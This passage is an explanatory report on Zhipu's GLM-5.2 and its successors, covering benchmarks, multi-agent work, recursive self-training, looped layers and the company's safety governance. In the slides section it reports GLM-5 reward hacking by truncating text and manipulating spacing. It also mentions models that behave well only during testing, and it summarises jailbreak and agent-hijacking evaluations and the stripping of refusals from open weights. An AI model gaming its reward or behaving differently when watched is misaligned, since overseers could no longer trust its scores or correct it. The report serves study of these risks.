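The Decoder reads Zhipu's chart as showing that High effort gives nearly the full coding performance, while Max uses far more tokens for very little gain. The long-task scores in the model card come from runs at maximum effort, so they reflect the setting that uses the most tokens. GLM-5.2 also produces more output than GLM-5.1, so some of its improvement came with higher token use per task. Willison quotes the testing company Artificial Analysis, which measured 43,000 output tokens per task for GLM-5.2 on its general index, against 26,000 for GLM-5.1.

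### Four tests of long coding work

Zhipu's model card compares GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.1 and with three closed models of the time: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It leaves out Anthropic's stronger Fable and Mythos models. The Decoder explains that Anthropic had withdrawn Fable shortly after launch and never released Mythos broadly.

| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.1 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
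|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE ("dominance") | Proximal | 74.4 | 30.5 | 75.1 | 72.6 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | Abundant AI | 13.0 | 1.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| PostTrainBench | PostTrainBench | 34.3 | 20.1 | 37.2 | 28.4 | 21.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Zhipu | 81.0 | 63.5 | 85 | 84 | 74 |

FrontierSWE contains open-ended engineering problems, such as improving a compiler or training a model to predict protein structure. The company Proximal created the test and ran the evaluation. In June the test had 17 tasks. According to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*, agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task and solved almost none of them. GLM-5.2's 74.4 therefore cannot be the share of tasks it solved, although The Decoder prints it as a percentage. The name "dominance" suggests that the score compares a model's results with those of other models,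 in which case it would change as new models were added. In August Zhipu reported only 67.5 for GLM-5.2 on the same test. A new version followed in September. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes it as having 34 tasks and a plain average score, so its results cannot be compared with those from June.

SWE-Marathon is easier to interpret. It has 20 tasks that would take a human expert between 40 and 400 hours, and agents get between two and ten hours. One task is to write a C compiler in the programming language Rust that passes 896 comparisons with a standard compiler. Another is to rebuild Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, in a different language. Partial work gets no credit. If Abundant AI followed the published procedure of five attempts per task, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 13 of 100 attempts and GLM-5.1 in one.

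With so few attempts, the margin of error is about three points either way, so GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were level. Opus 4.8 succeeded twice as often, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. Still, the underlying difference might be small. By the earlier arithmetic, success rates of 26% and 13% over 2,347 independent steps correspond to reliabilities of about 99.94% and 99.91% per step. A long, all-or-nothing test magnifies such differences, which helps explain why GLM-5.2 looks close to Opus on shorter tasks and far behind on this one.

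*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests agents on a part of AI research called post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. It gives an agent ten hours and one powerful graphics chip to improve a small model's score in a particular subject. *TrainExplorer* (2026), which uses GLM-5.2 as one of its agents, lists 28 combinations of four small models and seven subjects, including mathematics, programming and health. In March the best agent averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the versions that the small models' own makers had post-trained. GLM-5.2 scored 34.3, clearly better than the best agent in March but still well below the makers' versions.

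GLM-5.2's rank is less certain because the two sources list different scores for Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists Opus 4.8 at 34.1, which puts GLM-5.2 narrowly first, and Fable 5 at 30.7. Zhipu's own card lists Opus 4.8 at 37.2, about three points ahead of GLM-5.2 in second place.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests how well a model works at a computer's command line. Its tasks are shorter, and Desai and colleagues note that top agents finish most Terminal-Bench tasks within an hour. It is also the only one of the four tests that Zhipu ran itself, with a limit of four hours per task. The card also lists a score of 82.7 for GLM-5.2 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but Zhipu removed the time limit for those runs, which favours a model that uses a lot of tokens. Zhipu gives two slightly different scores for GLM-5.1, 63.5 in the card and 62.0 on the project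 page. Neither detail undermines the large improvement over GLM-5.1, but high scores on this test are weak evidence of ability on harder work. Zhipu later reported a score of 4.6 for GLM-5.2 on the test's successor, Terminal-Bench 3.0.

Together, the tests support Zhipu's claim of a substantial improvement within one generation, and the three longest come from outside evaluators. They do not show how much of the improvement came from the new architecture. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model with more post-training, and in Zhipu's August results it scored 42.5 on a revised SWE-Marathon, against 19.4 for GLM-5.2. IndexShare reduces the computation needed to process long contexts, but a model also needs training to use them. The tests also last hours at most, while the work 字母榜 describes could take weeks.

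### Small gains and missing abilities

The improvement was uneven. On the November 2025 edition of HMMT, a mathematics competition, the score rose only from 94.0 to 94.4, partly because it was already close to the maximum. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the score rose from 52.3 to 54.7 with tools, but by more than nine points without them. The score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing existing software, rose by less than four points. On Tool-Decathlon, a test of work with many different tools, GLM-5.2 scored 48.2, still well behind Opus 4.8 at 59.9.

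Willison informally tests new models by asking them to draw animals by writing code. He found GLM-5.2's pelican on a bicycle very good, but its opossum on an electric scooter much worse than GLM-5.1's. Two drawings prove little, but they suggest that a newer model is not necessarily better at everything.

The clearest gap is image input, since GLM-5.2 reads and produces only text. Zhipu has separate vision models, but Willison notes that the most recent one, GLM-5V-Turbo, does not have open weights. A text-only agent can build a web page, run tests and read the error messages, but it cannot see that a button covers a heading, which limits its ability to correct its own mistakes. On four SWE-Marathon tasks, a separate agent operates the finished program through its screen, and a fault there can fail the attempt even if every other test passes. Li said that Zhipu similarly uses vision models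 to check its own models' work.

Willison had assumed that a model needed image input to design web pages, so he was impressed that GLM-5.2, which takes no image input, ranked second on a leaderboard where people vote on web page designs. A model can evidently learn a lot about appearance from code alone.

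## Teams of agents and models that train themselves

The July memo's next two research directions both depend on better checking, because models often misjudge their own work and can treat a program with a hidden fault as finished. In one, many agents divide a job and review each other's work. In the other, which Tang calls full self-training, models produce the tasks, data and feedback used to train later models. Zhipu has published a great deal about training but little about teams of agents.

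### Dividing a job among agents

Tang's "autonomous agent systems" give each agent a speciality. 字母榜 describes one agent planning the job while others do research, write code, test it and look for flaws. If the job is big enough, further agents allocate computing power and check the others' work. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* calls such agents "digital employees", the memo's phrase. A digital employee is a model with a role, a set of tools and permission to act without instructions at every step.

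The Standard also mentions "autonomous-driving level productivity" as the goal. The comparison suggests that a person would set the goal and leave the work to the system, but it doesn't define a measurable level. According to 字母榜, Tang used to talk about one-person companies, in which one human directs many agents, and now thinks there may be "no-person companies", in which AI does most of the work from management down.

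Suppose a delivery firm asks for a web page that lists late parcels. The planning agent turns the request into a checklist: the page must load, show every parcel that has missed its promised time, and let staff filter by depot. A research agent reads the firm's code and reports where the database stores the promised times. One coding agent writes the database query and another writes the page. A testing agent builds the program, opens it in a browser and tests each item on the checklist. A review agent compares the code with the original request and sends back any faults. The agent that allocates computing power might run the two coding jobs at the same time and reserve the most expensive model for the review. Finally, a person at the firm accepts or rejects the page.

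Zhipu has published a working version of the testing step. The technical report *GLM-5* describes a procedure that builds a web project, then has a judge agent click through the pages, read the code and pass or fail each item on a checklist. Human experts scored 130 of the same items and agreed with the judge on 94%. Most disagreements were about how a page looked.

Under this procedure, GLM-5 satisfied 71% of the checklist items on projects built with React, a common toolkit for web pages, but only 34.6% of its projects satisfied every item. About two-thirds of the projects therefore contained at least one fault that a person or another agent would have had to find.

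### How errors spread

In the parcel example, suppose the research agent reports that the database stores local times when it stores Greenwich time. The query, the page and the tests all rely on that report, so the tests pass and the reviewer sees code that matches the plan, but the page lists the wrong parcels. The agents' agreement is very weak evidence that the page is right, because they all share the same mistake. To catch it, one of them would have to check the database again, or a person would have to notice that a parcel on the page had arrived on time.

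Copies of one model have a similar problem even without a shared report. If a reviewer misses one fault in ten, adding a second reviewer with unrelated blind spots reduces that to one in a hundred, while adding a copy with identical blind spots doesn't reduce it at all. Zhipu's judge agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a competitor's model, so it probably shared fewer blind spots with GLM-5 than another copy of GLM-5 would have.

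字母榜 warns that larger agent teams bring muddled communication, duplicated work and errors that amplify each other, and argues that organisation limits these teams more than size does. Zhipu hasn't published rules for which agent may change what, or whose objection stops the job. The Beijing Municipal Government says GLM-5.2 is strong at "multi-agent collaboration" but gives no figures.

One of Zhipu's best-known demonstrations of long autonomous work used a single model. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* reports that Zhipu asked GLM-5.1 to build a Linux desktop as a web application, with no starter code. After each round, the model reviewed its output and identified what was missing. Zhipu says the model had built a working desktop after eight hours, with a file browser, a text editor and games.

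Zhipu uses a small team of agents to make training material. *GLM-5* describes how a language model drafts programming tasks, a construction agent turns each draft into a working exercise with its own tests, and a refining agent checks the result against human-written rules. The refining agent also looks for shortcuts that would let a model pass without solving the task. Zhipu trained GLM-5 on thousands of exercises from this pipeline.

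### How a model learns from tasks it makes

In self-training, a model proposes a task and attempts it many times, something checks the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards the ones that succeeded. The improved model can then attempt harder tasks, and the cycle repeats. 字母榜 describes a version called self-play, in which one AI sets and answers the questions while another finds faults and gives scores. Self-play saves engineers' time because they no longer have to supervise every step, though it may not save computing power.

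Programming suits this method because a computer can check an answer by running it. For *GLM-5*, Zhipu collected real bug reports from public software projects, along with programmers' fixes. Software then rebuilt each project as it stood before the fix and sorted its tests into those that fail before the fix and pass after it, which show whether a new attempt solves the problem, and those that pass both times, which show whether the attempt has broken something else. Zhipu built more than 10,000 such environments in nine programming languages.

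The training step is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is adjusted towards attempts that score well. GLM-5 makes *K* attempts at the same task, and each attempt *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ, for example 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. The training system compares each reward with the group's average:

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₖ) / *K*

If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Each success scores +0.75 and becomes more likely, while each failure scores −0.25 and becomes less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

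A self-training system has to keep producing tasks at the edge of what the model can do. To train GLM-5 in mathematics and science, Zhipu chose problems that its earlier model GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but that two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could. Part of GLM-5's training thus relied on competitors' closed models to identify which hard problems were solvable. A developer trying to surpass every existing model would not have that help.

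*GLM-5* also describes an agent that turns web pages about programming into exercises. The agent runs a validation script on each exercise and revises it until the script passes. This closely resembles the loop in the memo, but the script can only check that an exercise works, not whether it teaches anything useful.

### Where answers are hard to check

In January, Tang said that models could improve through their own exploration in fields with definite results, such as mathematics and programming. A Longport article on his remarks adds that "verifiable space" is scarce in complicated web tasks. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a travel plan or a market report is good, whereas a program passes or fails its tests.

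Zhipu ran into this problem when it trained GLM-5 to make presentation slides. The reward depended partly on measurements of the finished page, such as the width and height of each element. The model found ways to score well without making better slides, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, it cut off text that was too long or manipulated the spacing. Zhipu changed the software that displayed and measured the slides to close these loopholes. The share of pages with the correct proportions, which a computer can measure, then rose from 40% to 92%. Human judges saw a much smaller improvement, preferring GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's in 67.5% of comparisons.

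For general conversation, Zhipu combined fixed rules with two kinds of model that act as judges. *GLM-5* reports that judges trained to output a score are efficient but easier to exploit than judges that write out an evaluation, which are less consistent. Zhipu also added answers written by human experts because it found that training a model on its own answers tends to make its style wordy and formulaic. That finding is evidence against removing people from training entirely, at least for writing.

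### GLM-5's training and the slime system

Zhipu first pre-trained GLM-5 to predict text, using 27 trillion tokens with an early emphasis on code and reasoning. In a middle stage, it gradually lengthened the training texts to about 200,000 tokens and added some ten million pairs of software problems and proposed fixes. It then trained the model to imitate good examples of conversation, reasoning and agent work. When an example contained a mistake and its correction, Zhipu left the mistake in the example but did not train the model to reproduce it, so that the model could learn to recover from errors.

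Zhipu then ran three rounds of reinforcement learning, first on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general conversation. Each round can damage what the model learned earlier, so Zhipu finished with distillation, in which the model learns from saved versions of itself that still have the older skills.

Agent tasks can make reinforcement learning inefficient because some attempts take far longer than others. If 31 attempts finish in ten minutes and one takes two hours, a system that waits for the whole group leaves most of its chips idle for 110 minutes. Zhipu's reinforcement learning software, slime, avoids this wait by working asynchronously. One set of chips produces attempts continuously, another trains on batches of finished ones, and the system regularly copies the updated weights back to the first set. A central program can manage more than a thousand attempts at once.

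The drawback is that a long attempt may begin under one version of the model and end under a later one, so it no longer shows what the current model would do. Zhipu discards attempts whose oldest part is too many versions out of date. It also ignores individual tokens whose probability has changed too much and excludes failures caused by a crash in the test environment.

Small inconsistencies between the two sets of chips can also ruin the training. GLM-5's performance collapsed within a few training steps when Zhipu used a fast routine for selecting earlier tokens that did not always pick the same ones. Zhipu switched to a slightly slower routine that gives the same result every time.

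The project page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* says that slime "substantially improves training throughput" and lists it among the tools outsiders can use to train GLM-5 models further. *GLM-5* explains the design in detail and compares the finished model with GLM-4.7 and Claude Opus 4.5, one of the leading closed models of the time, but it doesn't say how much faster the whole system is.

| Test | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
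|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 73.8 | 77.8 | 80.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 41.0 | 56.2 | 59.3 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 52.0 | 62.0 | 37.0 |
| AIME 2026 I (competition mathematics) | 92.9 | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| Vending-Bench 2 (final balance of a simulated business) | $2,377 | $4,432 | $4,967 |
| Zhipu's chained programming tasks | 43.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 |

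The largest gains are in work with tools, which the agent training was meant to improve. GLM-5 was still more than nine points behind Opus on the chained tasks, where a model makes a series of changes to the same program and later changes depend on earlier ones. The table does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since GLM-5 also had a new attention method and more training data.

GLM-5.3 is a cleaner test because it kept GLM-5.2's base model. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain, including a 50% improvement on Zhipu's own coding test, to post-training. More post-training could evidently still improve the model a lot, although the card doesn't specify how much of the new training material came from models rather than people.

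### What Zhipu means by "fully self-training"

At a results briefing at the end of August, Zhipu's managers said the next flagship model would focus on full self-training, from pre-training to post-training. According to 字母榜's *智谱要用50亿美元织一张网* (2026), they said the hardest part was self-judgement, meaning that a model would have to decide for itself when to stop training and how to correct its errors. In May, Tang had called this ability the tipping point.

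A stock exchange notice in September gave the first proper definition of self-training. 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* reports that the next generation of GLM is to train in environments that the previous generation built. Models would generate and filter training data and help improve the software that trains and runs them, while agents would turn real work into exercises. Zhipu calls this recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps make a better one.

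Despite the name, people would still make spot checks on the data. The aim stated in the notice is to end complete dependence on human labelling, which leaves room for some of it. An agent would also write the program that checks whether an exercise has been solved. If that program contained a mistake, the next model would learn to give answers that pass the faulty check, much as the agents in the parcel example all relied on one wrong report.

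凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) says that 60% of the funds Zhipu raised that month were for recursive self-improvement. But 陈 (2026), in *335亿！智谱拿下新融资，押注RSI*, reports that this share covers not only self-training research but also the next GLM model and the computing equipment for training models and serving customers. The amount for self-training alone is not public.

### An agent that improved Zhipu's servers

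On 17 September Tang described what he saw as an early form of the loop. Zhipu had moved GLM-5.3-Flash onto more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. Within two weeks the chips were handling all of the model's traffic, and the system was processing 3.2 times as much work as at the start. An "Infra Agent" (infrastructure agent) had helped find the bottlenecks and change the code.

Tang's team found that the agent was rarely stuck for lack of coding ability. More often, it didn't know why a change had made things worse. A full test took hours, and a message that throughput had fallen by 20% didn't show which part of the system to examine. The engineers therefore gave the agent quick checks on small parts of the system, which they called dense feedback. These checks could show whether a calculation was correct, where the time went, or which of two options was faster under given conditions.

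APPSO's *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* describes how the agent fixed a delay in moving stored data between chips. The transfer was supposed to run alongside other work, but in some cases it added more than 30% to the running time. The agent traced the program's calls from one programming language into another and found that the code did not release a lock in time, which delayed the transfer. The repair cut the overhead to below 1%, according to 凤凰网. In another case, the agent found that rounding errors built up as texts grew longer. Flash Linear Attention, a public software project, has accepted the correction, so outsiders can inspect it.

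The headline figure calls for caution because the starting point was a new model on unfamiliar chips with immature software, where a large early gain is to be expected. Engineers also worked on the system, and reports differ on how much the agent did. Yicai's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026) credits the agent with most of the work, while APPSO credits both the agent and the engineers. The model did not exactly improve itself either, since GLM-5.3 powered the agent and the servers ran GLM-5.3-Flash.

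This kind of progress also has a limit, because no one can keep tripling the speed of the same chips. The final cost per token was close to that of common Nvidia systems, so much of the gain was catching up with a known standard. Faster servers allow more experiments, but they do not by themselves make a model more intelligent.

Tang wrote, "We are still far from recursive self-improvement, but the smallest loop already exists." People still set the goals, built the feedback and reviewed every high-risk change. Yicai also reports an idea closer to self-training, in which each job the agent completes can become an exercise for the next model because it comes with working checks. Zhipu has not published a comparison showing how much a later model gained from such exercises.

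By November, Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI. Levi Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang also saw new risks for human oversight.

### How much AI research agents can do

GLM-5.2's result on PostTrainBench, a measurement from outside Zhipu, suggests that an agent can do a useful part of the work of training a model without supervision. The result is still well below what professional teams achieved without the ten-hour limit. The test also provides the goal and the scoring, and the agent doesn't have to choose a worthwhile question or invent a new kind of model. Tang's plan would eventually need agents to do both.

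In a September article, 字母榜 judges the whole industry to be far from full self-training. It mentions OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol did all the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, from loose instructions. That goes further than anything Zhipu has reported, though it is also a company's account of its own model. 字母榜 considers recursion the difficult part, because each generation has to be better than the last without human guidance. Models may overrate their own work, and repeated training on their own output can make them worse. 字母榜 argues that until someone shows gains over several generations, self-training is a more automated form of the old method.

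### Layers that run twice

On 23 November Zhipu announced GLM-5.4, its first "looped" model. The loop takes place inside a single calculation and does not change the model's weights, so it is not recursive self-improvement.

Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes Zhipu's explanation that a looped model runs a group of layers several times, "refining the hidden states from the previous pass". Hidden states are the lists of numbers that represent the text as it moves through the network. This lets the model do more computation per token without more parameters. Three days earlier, the American company Thinking Machines Lab had announced a model that runs its middle layers three times.

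In *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, Maier (2026) reports that GLM-5.4 runs its first 26 layers once, layers 27 to 54 twice, and the last 24 once. Each token therefore goes through 106 layer steps instead of 78, about 36% more. Zhipu started from the GLM-5 base model and continued training with the loop in place, because looped models trained from scratch have tended to fall behind ordinary ones.

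At first, the second pass overwrote the results of the first. The numbers grew with each pass, and the later layers received inputs unlike those in training. Zhipu added a gate that controls how much each pass can change each token. To save memory, the second pass reuses the stored information the first pass selected about earlier tokens and adds only a 128-token window of its own.

Zhipu tested the idea on a model with 30 billion parameters, with and without the loop. The looped version did better on all five published tests. Its score rose from 19.2 to 30.4 on AIME25, a mathematics competition, and from 71.7 to 75.1 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. It also wrote 2% to 15% fewer tokens. Training the looped version took about 10% more computing power, so the architecture may not account for all of the improvement, and a model 25 times as large may not improve as much.

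Zhipu claims that GLM-5.4 is comparable in intelligence to models with two to three trillion parameters, but its announcement included no benchmark scores. A chart in its documentation shows GLM-5.4 winning 51.1% of comparisons with GLM-5.3 and losing 23.1%, without identifying the tasks or the judges. Zhipu admits that the model tends to engage in "marathon thinking", reflecting and correcting itself at length, which improves accuracy but takes time and money. In early outside coding tests cited by Maier, GLM-5.4 at maximum effort took about four times as long as a competing model.

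## Safety constraints in Zhipu's plan

In the July memo, Tang's one safety condition for self-training is that a system may rewrite its own code only inside a secure sandbox, an isolated environment that contains its mistakes. His other safety proposals come under the memo's fourth research direction, 极致安全治理, which TechNode translates as "extreme safety governance" and The Standard as "ultimate security governance". The Chinese word 安全 can mean either safety or security. The principle is that constraints must become stronger as a model becomes more capable. Tang explains why and names the research he wants to fund, but he gives no rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

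### What Tang proposes

In 36Kr's text, Tang argues for urgency by citing a leading foreign model that its maker had held back from full release because of the risks, and a warning from the company's head that AI would reshape the global balance of power. He names neither the model nor the executive, though Anthropic's Mythos fits the description. Tang concludes that research on superintelligence must advance together with research on "superalignment", the problem of keeping systems more capable than people in line with human aims. He argues that once a technology can change the course of civilisation, its survival and society's willingness to allow its use depend on its safety.

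Besides the danger that mistakes will spread, 字母榜 warns that a model that has trained itself may reach decisions in ways even its developers cannot follow.

Tang's main remedy is to build the constraints into training. He rejects safety patches added from outside, and wants ethics, social norms and national law to become basic "axioms" in the model's "value function". In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward a model can expect from a given situation, but Tang seems to mean the aims of training in general. Training can make behaviour more likely but cannot guarantee it, so "axioms" is too strong a word. GLM-5, for example, had already learned to earn rewards for its slides by cutting off text that was too long. The axioms could also conflict. Tang writes that AI must serve both human wellbeing and national strategy, but does not explain which should prevail when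 they diverge.

He also wants to fund mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field look inside a neural network for the parts that produce a particular answer, and may switch one off to see whether the answer changes. If the method worked well enough, they could use it to detect a model that had learned to behave only during testing, which they might never discover from its answers alone.

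Tang promises resources "on the order of ten billion" (百亿级) for this work, without stating a currency or a period. If he means yuan, the sum is about three times Zhipu's total research spending in 2025 and roughly a third of what it raised from the July share sale. According to 字母榜, Zhipu announced three uses for the sale proceeds: core research and computing, commercial expansion and acquisitions, and working capital. Safety is not a separate item, so money for interpretability would have to come from the research share, which also funds the training of new models.

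### What the memo leaves out

The memo contains no thresholds, tests or conditions for stopping, so nobody could show that Zhipu had broken its principle that constraints should grow with a model's abilities. To apply that principle, a company would first have to measure those abilities. It could choose one to watch, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack without human help, and a test for it. It would then set one score that triggers stronger protection and a higher one that stops the release, and name the person who can enforce the decision.

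In his letter to staff, Tang celebrates the open release of GLM-5.2 but doesn't say when Zhipu would withhold a successor. The omission is awkward because he treats another company's decision to withhold a model as a warning. Still, a two-minute letter is an unlikely place for risk thresholds. Companies usually put those in a safety framework, and Zhipu had promised two years earlier to publish one.

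### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government, which organised the summit with South Korea, named Zhipu among them. The signatories agreed to assess risks at every stage of a model's life, set thresholds for unacceptable risk and explain how they would keep their models below them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. If they could not reduce the risks enough, they would not develop or deploy the model. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported, and were to settle the thresholds by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks them faces no penalty.

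Two years later, Zhipu had still not published a framework, according to its answers to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute grades AI companies twice a year, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes Zhipu's answers in an appendix.

| Subject | Zhipu's answer |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | None published yet |
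| Independent tests for dangerous abilities before release | None commissioned |
| Plan for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial | Internal only, because the field is changing fast and solutions are uncertain |
| Technical safety staff | "10+", working on immediate product safety |
| Duty to report a model that exceeds the unacceptable-risk threshold | Yes, to a regulator only |
| Emergency response | Tested return to an earlier model within 12 hours, a live drill, a named incident commander and government contacts |

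The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so none of this covers GLM-5.2. Zhipu supplied the answers itself, and outsiders cannot check most of them. As written, some are stronger than those of better-known companies. OpenAI, for instance, answered that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body about a model that exceeded its risk threshold. Zhipu's answer to that question implies that it has some internal threshold. In that case, the memo's omission would reflect what Zhipu discloses as much as what it plans.

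Zhipu's answer about staffing does not fit the memo well. Zhipu described its Safety Center as working on jailbreak prevention (stopping users from talking a model out of its rules), safety classifiers and an "online safety controller". Much of this work adds protection around the model, much like the patches that Tang says Zhipu has abandoned. Zhipu listed no interpretability team. A group of just over ten people could not sensibly spend ten billion yuan, even if a large share went on chips, so the plan would need a research organisation that Zhipu did not report having in June. Zhipu also does not appear to have published a safety framework since the memo.

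### The outside grades

Seven experts on AI research and governance graded nine companies for the July index. Zhipu came fifth, just ahead of Alibaba Cloud. The table compares both with Anthropic, which had the highest overall score.

| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | B- |
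| Existential safety | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | B+ |
| Overall (out of 4.3) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | C+ (2.66) |

Zhipu's score in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* fell from 1.12, a D, in the December 2025 edition. The July edition added measures of safety incidents and military use, which may explain part of the fall. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which faced the same changes, lost only 0.01 and 0.03 points.

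The reviewers found Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited its emergency response. They also wrote that its rating owed more to Chinese regulation than to the company's own leadership, and that leaving everything to government guidance was "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute used the same words about Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, so the criticism applies to the Chinese companies as a group and is weak evidence about Zhipu in particular. A low grade can also mean the reviewers had little to read. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at Zhipu, which had no public channel for staff to report concerns and no known cases of retaliation.

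One reviewer doubted that interpretability, the research Tang wants to fund most heavily, could serve as a company's main safety strategy. The reviewer argued that "detection is not prevention" and that looking inside a model leaves out the circumstances in which people use it. The index also mentions American allegations that Zhipu supports the Chinese military, which Zhipu denies. These allegations are relevant to Tang's pairing of human wellbeing with national strategy.

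According to the Future of Life Institute, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if a model approached certain limits. Their published frameworks did not prevent this, but they let reviewers compare the old pledges with the new ones. Zhipu has published nothing comparable that anyone could hold it to, apart from the general promise it signed in Seoul.

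### How GLM-5.2's safeguards performed

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with many coding scores but no results for its safeguards, cyber abilities or resistance to attack. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), provided some of these results. The US government has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones, but the assessment describes its methods in detail and includes some findings that favour Zhipu.

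CAISI first sent the model 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten tasks with a less obvious harmful purpose, which involved building working attacks on a browser component, although each task could run to 300 messages. The model had evidently learned to recognise hostile wording better than harmful tasks that lack it, which is a serious weakness in a model designed for long tasks.

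GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

GLM-5.2 did well against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. When an automated system kept inventing new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models but not as long as the American closed models.

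These comparisons do not isolate the effect of training, because CAISI ran the downloaded Chinese models without extra filters, as a private user would, but left the American companies' filters on. Zhipu's own service may block requests that the downloaded model answers.

### Finding bugs as well as Mythos

In late June the Wall Street Journal reported that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding software bugs. According to 字母榜, the cybersecurity company Semgrep ran the tests and found GLM-5.2 roughly equal to Mythos on certain flaw-detection tests and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on particular tasks. The report attracted attention because Anthropic had kept Mythos from the general public, partly because of its skill at this work, while anyone could download GLM-5.2.

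Asokan (2026), in *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos*, reports the finding about bugs accurately, but the headline overstates it by omitting the limitation. Miquel Vila, a geopolitical risk consultant, objected in UnHerd (2026) that a strong result on one benchmark does not put China in the lead, and that Chinese models still trail in broader abilities such as working autonomously.

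CAISI's measurements support this objection for cybersecurity itself. The tests below start after the stage Semgrep reportedly measured, or go beyond it. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and scores how far it gets towards a working attack, while CTF-Archive consists of hacking puzzles. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for these tests to measure their full ability.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
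|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive, hardest set | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber work when it came out, at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Semgrep's finding can still be right, because spotting a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Zhipu's own August scores show a similar gap between the two.

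Zhipu probably developed this ability deliberately, since bug hunting was Tang's usual example of a long task. The company was therefore pursuing a skill that attackers also want, and its release material included no measurement of how easily they could use it.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it could return to an earlier model within 12 hours, but this works only on servers it controls. If Zhipu found a dangerous fault in GLM-5.2, it could correct its own service and publish a new version, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded or make anyone install the new one.

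The safeguards are just as hard to enforce. A model learns in training to refuse certain requests, and this behaviour is stored in its weights. Anyone with the weights can train or alter them further until the model refuses less often or not at all, and the MIT licence allows this. For this reason CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Tang's preference for built-in values over outside filters has an advantage for open weights, because the download includes the values but not the filters, although a determined user can still remove the values.

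Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used this argument against open models since at least July 2023, when he testified to the US Senate. As 字母榜 summarises it, the maker of a closed model can shut it down, change it and trace people who abuse it, while the maker of an open one can do none of these things. The argument suits Amodei's business, which sells closed models, but it holds regardless of who makes it. Open models also affect rules made in other countries. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 model on national security grounds, and Asokan asks whether such restrictions can hold while equivalent tools are freely available from China. CAISI's scores suggest that GLM-5.2 was not yet fully equivalent, but the same question will arise with each stronger release.

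The usual reply is that defenders gain the same tool. Tang makes a broader form of this argument, writing that real security comes from open collaboration and supervision. A hospital or a small software company could run GLM-5.2 on rented servers to search its own code for flaws, without sending that code to an AI company or waiting for permission to use Mythos. The argument is stronger because GLM-5.2 is much better at finding flaws, which is mostly what defenders need, than at turning them into attacks.

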